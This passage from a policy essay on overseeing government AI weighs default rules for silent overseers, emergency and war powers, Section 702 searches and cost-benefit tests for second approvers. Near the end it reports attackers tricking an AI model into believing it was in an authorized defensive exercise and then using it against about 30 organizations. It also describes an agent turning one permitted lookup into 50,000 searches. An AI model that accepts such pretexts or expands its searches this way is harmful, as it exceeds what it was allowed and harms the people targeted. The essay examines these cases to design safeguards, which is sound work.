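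A party's support for a check depends on how often it expects to govern. Suppose a check leaves a party 10 points worse off, in whatever it values, for each term it holds the presidency, and 15 points better off for each term its rivals do. A party that expects to govern half the time gains 2.5 points a term on average (0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10), while one that expects to govern 70% of the time loses 2.5. Checks on government AI are therefore easiest to pass when neither party is confident of winning, and a party that thinks AI will help it stay in power has less reason to accept them.

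Congress can create some of that uncertainty by delaying a check until after the next presidential election. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment similarly delays any change in members' pay until after a House election. The delay would leave the current president without that check for up to four years, which is a long time in AI. Congress could start the logging and reporting duties immediately and postpone only the power to refuse.

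## When the overseer does not answer

An overseer can quietly block an AI system by never replying, whereas a senator has to object to hold up a promotion. Sometimes nobody can reply because the overseers' seats are empty. In either case, the default rule determines what happens to a request that gets no answer in time.

The US Constitution uses both basic defaults, treating a president's silence on a bill as permission in one case and refusal in another. If the president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law. But if Congress has adjourned by then and the president can't send the bill back, it dies.

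Mixed defaults are also possible. If the overseer does not answer, the action might go ahead only for a short time or in a smaller form, or the decision might pass to a substitute.

### A simple rule for choosing

Suppose an overseer leaves a share s of all requests unanswered, regardless of their merits. As before, q is the abusive share of requests, H is the harm from one abuse, and B is the loss from one wrongful refusal.

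- If silence permits, unanswered abusive requests go ahead, which costs s × q × H per request on average.
- If silence forbids, the agency loses its unanswered legitimate requests, which costs s × (1 − q) × B.

Both expected harms include the factor s, so it cancels. Silence should count as permission when qH is less than (1 − q)B, however often the overseer is silent. The wait before the deadline does the same harm either way. If 1% of requests are abusive, silence should count as permission unless one abuse does more than 99 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal.

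### How people respond to a default

The rule assumes that the unanswered requests resemble all the others, and they often won't. An overseer who fears blame will answer the easy requests and leave the awkward ones unanswered. Suppose H is 50 times B, and 10 of 1,000 requests are abusive. Across all 1,000, q is 1%, so qH is 0.5B and (1 − q)B is 0.99B, and silence should count as permission. But if the overseer ignores 100 requests and 8 of those are abusive, q among them is 8%. Then qH is 4B and (1 − q)B is 0.92B, so silence should count as refusal.

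The default also affects how the executive behaves. Suppose a reviewer can read 40 requests a month, chosen at random, and an agency normally sends 50. If unanswered requests are approved by default, an abusive request has a 20% chance of getting through unread. If the agency sends 400, that chance rises to 90%. The agency then also has more reason to make abusive requests, which raises q.

If unanswered requests were denied by default instead, an agency that sent the same flood of requests would lose 90% of its legitimate ones, so it would have a good reason to send fewer. But the reviewer could then block nearly anything by reading slowly, without ever giving a reason.

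AI makes the problem worse, even if nobody means to flood the reviewer with requests. A model can draft 400 plausible requests in an afternoon, and an agency whose systems submit each step for approval could produce thousands. Having the reviewer's own AI answer them doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewer still hasn't responded.

### Emergencies that continue because Congress does nothing

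Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee studying one old emergency discovered that four were still in force. Declaring an emergency now gives a president access to powers in more than 130 statutory provisions, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, quoted in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (Somin, 2026). The act let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president couldn't veto, made each emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and required both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

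*Chadha* undid the first limit by ruling out legislative vetoes. In 1985 Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The switch seems to have weakened Congress, although its sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, thought it made little practical difference. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes him on this point. He reasoned that a disagreement between Congress and the president would end in the same impasse. But before the switch, majorities in both chambers could have ended the emergency themselves. Now, if every member votes, Congress needs 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto.

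A national emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice, not approval from Congress. congress.wiki's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) reproduces one such notice, from March 2026, for an emergency over malicious cyber activity that Barack Obama declared in 2015. Presidents occasionally miss the date. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that an emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, and that nobody seems to have ended or renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency.

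Congress has mostly ignored the six-month votes. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice in 1980 to consider Jimmy Carter's national emergency over Iran and left it in place. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting for about 25 years.

The Brennan Center had listed 91 declared emergencies by late June 2026. The president declared at least one more in August, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). On November 5, 51 were still active, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), so roughly 41 had ended. Presidents revoked most of those, and a few lapsed. Congress ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. The oldest active emergency, over Iran, dates from November 1979.

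Congress has tried to end others. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border but couldn't override his veto, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts. More recently, the Senate passed a resolution to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Brazil, and the House passed one on Canada in February 2026. By June neither had passed the other chamber. A chamber can also avoid a vote on ending an emergency. The House killed a motion to force action on Brazil by 200 votes to 198, and in 2019 a House rule suspended the act's fast procedure for the border emergency for the rest of that Congress.

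Members also have practical reasons to stay silent. With 51 emergencies, voting on each twice a year would take 102 votes in each chamber. New orders also come quickly. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts orders that mention an emergency but don't use the 1977 economic powers act. In one year of his second term, Trump issued about as many of these as any of his recent predecessors did in a whole presidency. Diamond works for a group that opposes many of these orders, but the count leaves out emergency powers that agencies used on the president's instructions.

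### The 60-day limit in the Iran war

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 uses the opposite default, so on paper Congress can stop a war by doing nothing. JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) explains that a president who sends US forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours, and must end the operation if Congress hasn't authorized it within 60 days. The president may take up to 30 more days, but only to withdraw the forces safely.

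Trump notified Congress of the Iran war on March 2, 2026, so the 60-day clock ran out on May 1, according to CBS News. Congress had not authorized the war, but a ceasefire had begun on April 7. The day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, PBS reports. Trump went further in a May 1 letter to Congress, declaring that the hostilities "have terminated", according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

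The ceasefire began 36 days after the notice, so if the clock had only paused, 24 days would remain when fighting resumed. If the hostilities had terminated, new strikes would start a fresh 60 days. A president could then fight for eight weeks, stop, and begin again without ever needing a vote.

The administration's reading has some merit, since a law meant to end unauthorized fighting has partly achieved its purpose if the shooting stops. But the US Navy was still blockading Iran, and NOTUS (2026) notes that Trump's letter didn't say he was withdrawing forces. JURIST argues that a ceasefire doesn't remove troops from imminent hostilities, which the law also covers. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* also rejects the administration's argument.

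Earlier presidents found other ways around the limit. In 2011 Obama's lawyers argued that the air campaign in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities", partly because US forces faced little danger. With autonomous weapons, presidents could make that argument in many more wars. Congress didn't take a clear position either. On one day that June, the House voted against both authorizing the campaign and cutting off most of its funding.

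A default that forbids action can therefore fail when the person it restrains also decides whether the time limit has started. The War Powers Resolution has no penalty, and courts have usually refused to hear lawsuits from members of Congress. An AI system's authority could expire more reliably. If surveillance software needed a new digital key from a court every 60 days, it would stop when the key expired, even if officials disagreed about what the law meant. The agency could still run a copy without the key requirement, but that would be much harder to pass off as an interpretation of the law.

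### Arms sales and their emergency waiver

A major arms sale can go ahead if Congress does nothing. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress 30 days before offering a large sale to most countries, or 15 days for close allies, and may then proceed unless Congress passes a law against it. Congress could once block a sale without the president's signature, but it gave up that power after *Chadha*, which the Niskanen Center argues shifted power significantly to the executive. Congress has apparently never blocked a sale under the present rule.

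The president can also skip the wait by certifying an emergency. Mike Pompeo, then the secretary of state, did so in May 2019 for 22 sales worth about $8.1 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed resolutions against some of the sales, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate couldn't override him. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the same power to speed up about $4 billion in weapons for Israel.

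An informal custom is stricter than the law. The State Department shows proposed arms sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees first and normally waits until they agree, so a silent member can hold up a sale for months. But the executive can ignore the custom, as it did in February 2025, when the department went ahead with more than $7 billion in sales to Israel although Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had not cleared them.

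### Boards without enough members

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who think their agency fired or punished them unlawfully. It needs two of its three members to decide a case. It lost its quorum in January 2017 and didn't regain it until March 2022. For two years the one remaining member, Mark Robbins, read files and recorded votes but could not decide cases alone. His term ended in February 2019, leaving the board with no members.

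Administrative judges kept making first decisions, but nobody could decide appeals from them, and 3,793 cases were waiting when the new members arrived. If a judge had upheld an employee's dismissal, it stood while the appeal waited. Congress addressed one urgent task in a 2017 law that let a single member extend orders temporarily stopping an agency from punishing a suspected whistleblower, but the law didn't help when there were no members at all.

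The new board had nearly cleared the backlog by early 2025, when Trump removed one of its members, Cathy Harris. Another retired, and the board again lacked a quorum until a new member joined that October.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs, including surveillance, and needs three of its five members for a quorum. On January 27, 2025, Trump fired its three Democrats, leaving one Republican and a seat that was already vacant. Two of them sued, and a district judge ordered their reinstatement that May, but an appeals court put the order on hold. The board has lacked a quorum since the firings. Staff can finish some existing work, and they published a report on facial recognition at airports in 2025. But the board can't begin major new reviews or issue findings of its own.

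The privacy board could never stop a program, so programs continue without its review when it is absent, and there is no queue of blocked requests from which to measure the effect of its absence. This is a serious weakness of any rule that treats an overseer's silence as approval, because a president who can fire the overseers can create that silence. If silence counted as refusal, the president would need a working board to get his own systems approved, but senators could then stop those systems by refusing to confirm members. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Senate can defeat a quorum in this way.

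### Making silence end a power, or fill a seat

Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that emergency powers lapse unless Congress renews them by increasingly large majorities. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority could then continue the powers for about two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. South Africa has a milder version, in which a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the members.

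At the 80% stage, 21 senators could end the powers. This would make a permanent emergency very unlikely, but it would also give those 21 great leverage during a real one. If Ackerman's scheme were an ordinary statute, a later majority could repeal it with the president's signature, so it would mostly force Congress to act openly to let emergency powers continue, which it now does by saying nothing.

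Several bills would keep the simple majority and change only what happens when Congress does not act. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes one under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Ilya Somin, a law professor, quotes the Brennan Center as saying that versions of this idea passed the relevant House and Senate committees overwhelmingly in 2024. None of them became law. A text dated June 2026 from the Office of Rep. Roy (2026) would likewise require a joint resolution to renew an emergency. Somin and Joshua Braver, also a law professor, prefer a limit of 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session.

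Under these bills, a majority in either chamber could end an emergency by declining to approve it, with no veto to override. The power would expire under a law that Congress had already passed, so this wouldn't be a legislative veto. A president could defeat the scheme by redeclaring the same emergency every 30 days, so a 2024 bill, as introduced, also restricted new declarations after Congress had let one lapse. Trump would probably veto any of these bills, as Diamond expects.

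The law professor Matthew Stephenson wants the opposite default for appointments. In *Can the President Appoint Principal Executive Officers Without a Senate Confirmation Vote?* (2013), he argues that if the Senate doesn't act on a nominee for an executive post within a reasonable time, its silence can count as consent. The Constitution requires the Senate's "Advice and Consent" but doesn't say that consent to a nominee requires a vote. Senators could still reject any nominee by voting no, but they could no longer do it by waiting.

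The main objection is that everyone has treated the Senate's silence as a lack of consent for more than two centuries. Under its rules, the Senate also returns unfinished nominations to the president at long recesses, which looks more like an answer than silence. Stephenson admits his proposal seems radical. It would help AI oversight only if presidents wanted the seats filled. It would have done nothing for the privacy board, which Trump emptied himself. It would also make it easier for a president to fill a board with loyalists whom the Senate had not yet questioned.

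### One request to extend a surveillance tool

Suppose a court has approved an agency's use of an AI tool to look for foreign agents in travel and phone records. The approval expires in 30 days. The agency asks the court for another year, but the judge doesn't answer.

Congress has already faced a similar question with Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. If the government has applied to renew an existing approval, the law lets that approval continue past its expiry date until the court rules. In 2016, after applying for renewal, the government told the surveillance court that National Security Agency analysts had been searching improperly for Americans' communications. The judge had a good reason to delay, and the court did not approve new rules until April 2017. The old approval remained in force in the meantime, so surveillance could continue without a new ruling.

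The table compares five defaults for the AI tool. It assumes that 5% of such requests are abusive, that a year of abuse does 50 units of harm, and that going a year without a legitimate tool loses 1 unit of benefit. Harm and benefit build up evenly over the year.

| If the judge is silent | Average loss | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs for the year | 2.50 | 0.05 × 50 |
| The tool stops | 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 |
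| The tool runs for one more month, then stops | 1.08 | 2.50 ÷ 12 + 0.95 × 11 ÷ 12 |
| The tool runs on current targets only | 0.63 | 0.25 + 0.38 |
| A substitute judge decides | 0.55 | 0.50 + 0.05 |

The fourth row assumes that barring new targets prevents 90% of the harm and keeps 60% of the value. The substitute approves 20% of abusive requests and 95% of legitimate ones, like the single reviewer in the earlier example.

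If the first judge never answers, allowing the extra month is worse than stopping the tool. The extra month is worthwhile only if the judge has at least a 35% chance of answering during it, assuming the judge is as accurate as the substitute. If the agency could renew the extension for itself every month, the result would soon be the same as in the first row.

The best design probably combines the last two rows. When the deadline passes, the request goes to a substitute judge, who has a week to answer. During that week, the tool may search only for people it was already approved to follow. If the substitute doesn't answer either, the tool stops. The court should also publish how many deadlines it missed, so that Congress can see whether the court needs more judges or the agency is sending too many requests.

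## Deciding which actions need a check

A missed deadline matters only if the action needed approval. Government AI systems may take thousands of actions a day, and an agency that sent them all to a second official would end up with either a backlog like Noem's or a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask when human friction is essential to liberty and where oversight most reduces the executive's capacity, but leave both questions to later research.

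### Five questions about an action

1. Can anyone undo it? An agency can unblock an internet address in a second, but it can't bring back someone it has killed.
2. How many people does it reach? A mistake in one benefit claim hurts one household. The same mistake in the rule for all claims can hurt hundreds of thousands.
3. Could it entrench the people who order it? Some actions weaken the courts, elections or overseers that would otherwise correct the mistake.
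4. How long can it wait?
5. How often would officials abuse such a power?

Irreversibility, reach and entrenchment all raise H, the harm from one abusive act. The time available determines D, the loss from delay, and q is the frequency of abuse. Refusals can also be irreversible. If people die because an evacuation was blocked, those deaths count toward B.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. He distinguishes between losing the flexibility to choose later and losing something different in kind from ordinary losses. For government AI, a practical test of whether an action can be undone is whether officials or a court could restore the person's position in time for it to matter. If an agency freezes someone's bank account for an hour, they can usually recover fully, but if the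 freeze lasts three months, they may lose their home.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli uses similar criteria for military systems. He would let a system collect sensor data or change position by itself. A person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure, and the system would abort if no answer came in time.

### When a second approver is worth the cost

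A second approver is worth having when

q × H × (fall in wrongful approvals) > (1 − q) × (B × (rise in wrongful refusals) + D)

The left side is the abuse that the second approver prevents, averaged over all requests. The right side is the loss from refusing or delaying more legitimate requests.

With the two independent reviewers from the earlier example, wrongful approvals fall from 20% to 4%, a drop of 0.16, and wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 9.75%, an increase of 0.0475. If one request in 1,000 is abusive (q = 0.001), and one abuse does 1,000 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal (H = 1,000 and B = 1), the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.999 × (0.0475 + D). Adding the second approver is worthwhile if D is below about 0.11, meaning that the delay takes less than about 11% of the average legitimate request's value. If an action loses 2% of its value every hour, the second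 approver has about five and a half hours to respond.

Nobody knows q or H to within 10%, and estimates of them could well be wrong by a factor of ten. The table gives the largest D at which a second approver is still worthwhile.

| | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.0001 | Never pays | Never pays | 0.11 |
| q = 0.001 | Never pays | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| q = 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.57 | 16.1 |

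The result depends almost entirely on q multiplied by H. If that product is below about 0.3, the extra refusals do more harm than the abuse they prevent would, even if the approver answers instantly. A tenfold error in estimating either quantity can therefore make a useful check look harmful, or the reverse. The calculation is most helpful for actions far from that threshold, where such an error doesn't change the answer.

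A limit above 1 means that a second approver would be better than none even if waiting destroyed the action's whole value. In that case, a ban may be better still. A ban stops the 4% of abusive requests that two reviewers would approve, but it also blocks the 90.25% of legitimate requests they would approve. With q at 0.001 and no delay, a ban is better once H exceeds about 22,500. If people could do the job nearly as well without AI, so that a ban loses only a tenth as much value, that threshold falls to about 2,250.

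Telling overseers about an action afterwards can also work better than requiring a second approver, because it doesn't block or delay anything. In the basic example, it does better if overseers find every abuse and can reverse more than about 56% of the harm from wrongful approvals. If they find only half of the abuses, a second approver who answers instantly does better, even if overseers reverse all the harm from the abuses they find.

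### What the search records show about abuse

Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, provides some of the few published figures that bear on q. The FBI can search messages collected under the law for those of particular Americans. In 2019 the bureau changed its systems to make staff record a reason for each of these searches, but Justice Department reviewers kept finding problems, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. After more changes in 2021 and 2022, an FBI audit found that 96% of searches followed the rules, up 14 points from the audit before those changes, according to HSToday. By 2025 the rate for searches about Americans was 98.6%, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

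Rule-breaking apparently fell from about 18% to 1.4%, but q measures abuse, and most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. If one violation in ten were deliberate, q would be 0.0014, close to the value in the example. If one in a hundred were deliberate, q would be 0.00014, and a second approver would no longer be worthwhile with H at 1,000.

The reported rate also leaves out some searches. A 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans' messages, but the Brennan Center describes an FBI filtering tool that let staff run searches that no one counted or tracked. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches and the compliance rate are therefore unknown for 2024 and 2025. The FBI reported 5,518 searches for 2024. At the official violation rate of 1.4%, about 77 of them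 broke the rules. If staff ran another 5,000 through the tool and 10% of those broke the rules, the overall rate would be 5.5%, about four times the official rate.

### Eight actions and their checks

The entries below are judgments, and an agency with better information might reach different ones.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | People affected | Risk of entrenchment | Time available | Likely abuse | Check |
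|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing flood relief | Partly | Thousands | Low | Hours | Low | None |
| Blocking hostile network traffic | Yes | An agency's users | Low | Seconds | Low | Emergency exception |
| Retaliatory cyberattack | Often not | Possibly millions, by accident | Low | Hours to weeks | Unknown | Joint approval |
| Lethal strike abroad | No | A few to hundreds | Low | Minutes to days | Unknown | Joint approval |
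| Searching citizens' data in bulk | No | Millions | High | Usually days | Uncertain | Joint approval, including a judge |
| Cutting off benefits | Partly | One person, or hundreds of thousands | Low | Weeks | Low, though mistakes are common | Notice |
| Using autonomous force at home | No | Potentially everyone | Very high | Hours, with people available | Rare but disastrous | Prohibition |
| Changing the system's instructions or access rules | Only while other checks still work | Everyone the system affects | High | Usually days | Unknown | Joint approval |

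Flood relief needs no approval beyond that of the official in charge, because delays can kill people and a misdirected truck can be rerouted. The official could steer help toward political supporters, but an auditor can later find that pattern in the logs of many deliveries. A second official approving deliveries one at a time would probably miss it.

Blocking hostile traffic takes effect within seconds and is easy to reverse, so it suits the kind of limited exception described for the cyber-defense agent. A retaliatory attack usually has neither feature. Malicious code can spread to hospitals and power companies uninvolved in the original attack, and the agency may have blamed the wrong country. There is usually time for a check, since the target's network will normally still be there the next day. Forethought wants several people, with AI help, to monitor and review offensive cyber work.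 It also points out that developers may struggle to train a model that helps only with defense, because an AI has to find a weakness to repair it.

A **lethal strike** needs a second person who can see recent evidence and refuse, for the reasons Minab showed. Oktenli's rule that silence means abort also fits most strikes, but it fits badly when soldiers are already under fire, since inaction could get them killed. Shooting down an incoming missile should fall under an emergency exception, but attacking the people who launched it can often wait for the second approver.

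**Searching citizens' data in bulk** is hard to undo because officials can delete a file but can't forget what they read. A government could also use such searches to find its opponents, so one approver should be a judge the president can't fire. Congress is now debating a version of this check. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under a one-year approval the surveillance court gave in March. The administration wants the law back, and advocacy groups want a warrant required before anyone searches for Americans' messages. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to renew the law through the annual defense bill before a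 new Democratic majority takes over and probably reforms it.

Opponents of a warrant rule are arguing about B. According to a report under the privacy board's name, cited by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), searches about Americans helped stop several threats to lives and infrastructure. The report is good evidence that the searches have value, but it doesn't establish how many of them a judge would have refused or delayed, which the inequality requires. The FBI reported 7,413 such searches for 2025, about 20 a day. Judges could probably read that many applications, but not millions from an AI system. They would have to approve the system's search method instead, with limits on whose records it covers and how many people it may single out.

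**Cutting off benefits** is where American courts have come closest to using the inequality. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the recipient's interest, the risk of a mistake, the likely value of another safeguard, and the burden on the government. It allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because a recipient who won later would get back pay. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before welfare payments stopped, because people with no other income may be unable to wait. An AI system should therefore notify the recipient and leave time for a human to hear any objection before the money stops.

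A new rule for deciding benefit claims should require joint approval, because one review covers everyone the rule affects. If two officials had each spent 100 hours examining Robodebt's averaging method, the review would have taken less than two seconds of staff time for each of the 400,000 people who received an unlawful debt.

Forethought tentatively suggests a ban on **autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home**. The weapons could still act against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could fight a human rebellion. The ban would also cover general-purpose robots if someone could quickly turn them into a fighting force. The case for the ban is strong because H is enormous and B is fairly small as long as a human army exists, but it weakens if governments shrink that army because they expect machines to replace soldiers. The ban would also need enforcement,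 for which Forethought elsewhere suggests geofencing, software that prevents a weapon from operating in certain places.

**Changing the system's instructions or access rules** can be dangerous even though an engineer can usually restore the old version. One changed line could switch off the logs, admit new users or remove the need for a second signature on everything else. For risky AI research inside companies, Forethought considers either allowing the work, logging it and later comparing it with the person's official duties, or having the AI refuse to help until several people sign off. Joint approval is safer for government systems, because a change that disables the log also prevents the later review. One official should still be able to tighten access immediately during a breach, as long as this can't lock out the overseers.

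### How much abuse to tolerate

The inequality already assumes that some abuse is acceptable. Two reviewers still approve 4% of abusive requests, and the agency stops adding reviewers when another would cost more than it saves. Vermeule (2015), in *Optimal Abuse of Power*, defends this way of thinking about government as a whole. He argues that the right amount of official abuse is greater than zero, for three reasons:

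- Preventing abuse is expensive, and inspectors can abuse their powers too. Someone has to watch them, and a circle of officials who all watch each other produces conflict and delay.
- A weak government leaves people exposed to private abuse, such as price-fixing by large companies.
- When conditions change faster, the gains from letting the executive act quickly grow, even if the risk of abuse grows as well.

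In his account, the people who built modern government agencies believed that a government free of all abuse would act too rarely, too late, and with too little expertise.

Vermeule attacks the opposite approach, which he calls precautionary, in a chapter of his 2014 book *The Constitution of Risk*. According to a summary from Harvard Law School, followers of this approach write rules as if any official who could abuse a power certainly will. Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that precautions create their own dangers. Separating the legislature from the executive might cause so much gridlock that the public turns to a strongman, though he considers this a remote possibility. Rules that treat officials as crooks may also drive away honest people who dislike working under suspicion. He would often rather deal with abuse after it happens, and quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes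 Jr., who thought that a state's power to tax couldn't become a power to destroy "while this Court sits".

The law professor Jonathan Turley replies in *A Fox in the Hedges* that the result depends on how much weight each risk gets, which Vermeule decides subjectively. Turley argues that if a president's growing power threatens the whole constitutional system, treating it as one risk among many is not optimal.

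This objection is strongest for actions that entrench the people who order them. Vermeule defines optimizing as making small improvements until further changes stop helping. That works only if people can notice a bad change and reverse it, and Holmes's remedy works only if a court is still sitting. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Cass Sunstein recommends that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A government might, for example, pay every year to keep enough trained soldiers and caseworkers to manage without its AI systems, even if those systems never failed.

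Lost self-government sometimes returns. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, found that 46% of democracies' shifts toward autocracy between 1900 and 2023 were later reversed, on average within five years of starting. But many recoveries don't last, and these recoveries all happened when rulers still needed many people to obey them.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters for H. Suppose a loss of self-government does 100 units of harm a year and lasts either 5 years or 50. With a 46% chance of recovery at 5 years, the average harm is 2,930 units. If AI cut that chance to 5%, the average would rise 63%, to 4,775. If the chance stayed at 46% but AI let the surviving regimes last 500 years, the average would be 27,230, more than nine times the original. The argument for extra caution therefore depends more on how long an entrenched government could last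 than on whether most such governments fall.

Vermeule could accept a ban on autonomous force at home, since he allows that weighing risks even-handedly may favor a strict rule in some areas. He would also insist on counting the ban's risks, such as leaving the country unable to defend itself. His approach is the better guide for flood relief or blocking network traffic, where mistakes don't destroy the means of correcting them.

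### Whether AI reviewers move the line

An AI reviewer can answer in seconds, which reduces D almost to zero. Suppose an action would lose 30% of its value while waiting for a human approver, well above the 11% limit in the basic example. An AI reviewer that wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests would still be worth adding if it stopped about 24% of the abusive requests that the first official would approve. That share seems low, but the reviewer would have to stop it even when officials or hackers were actively trying to fool it, and published error rates for AI reviewers of government actions are hard to find.

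Oktenli describes a 2025 case in which attackers linked to a foreign state convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, then used it against about 30 organizations. A reviewer that reads the requester's explanation is open to the same trick. He recommends that a mechanism outside the model decide whether the system has permission to act, so that nobody can get permission by arguing.

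He also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. An agent with permission to look up one person's travel records might run 50,000 searches and map an entire political movement. A reviewer that judged each search separately would approve them all. A limit on the running total would catch this, for instance by stopping the agent after 200 people until a human approved more.

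AI reviewers also repeat their mistakes. A model with a blind spot may miss the same abusive request every time, while a tired official who misses it once may catch it the next day. A single bad update could make the model refuse legitimate requests across the government at the same time.

An agency could limit the damage from wrongful refusals by having the AI send doubtful requests to a person instead of blocking them. Suppose the AI flags 80% of abusive requests and 5% of legitimate ones, and a human decides only the flagged ones. Wrongful approvals would fall from 20% to 7.2%, compared with 4% if a human second approver read everything. But 95% of legitimate requests would avoid the wait, so delay would reduce an action's value by about 1.5% on average instead of 30%. In the basic example, this arrangement is worthwhile, but sending every request to the human is not.

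An AI reviewer would help most with actions that can't wait for a second person, such as flood relief, where it could look for favoritism while the trucks are moving. Bulk searches and most lethal strikes usually leave time for human approval, so an AI reviewer should supplement the human approvers. The ban on autonomous force at home doesn't depend on D, and a faster reviewer is no reason to lift it.
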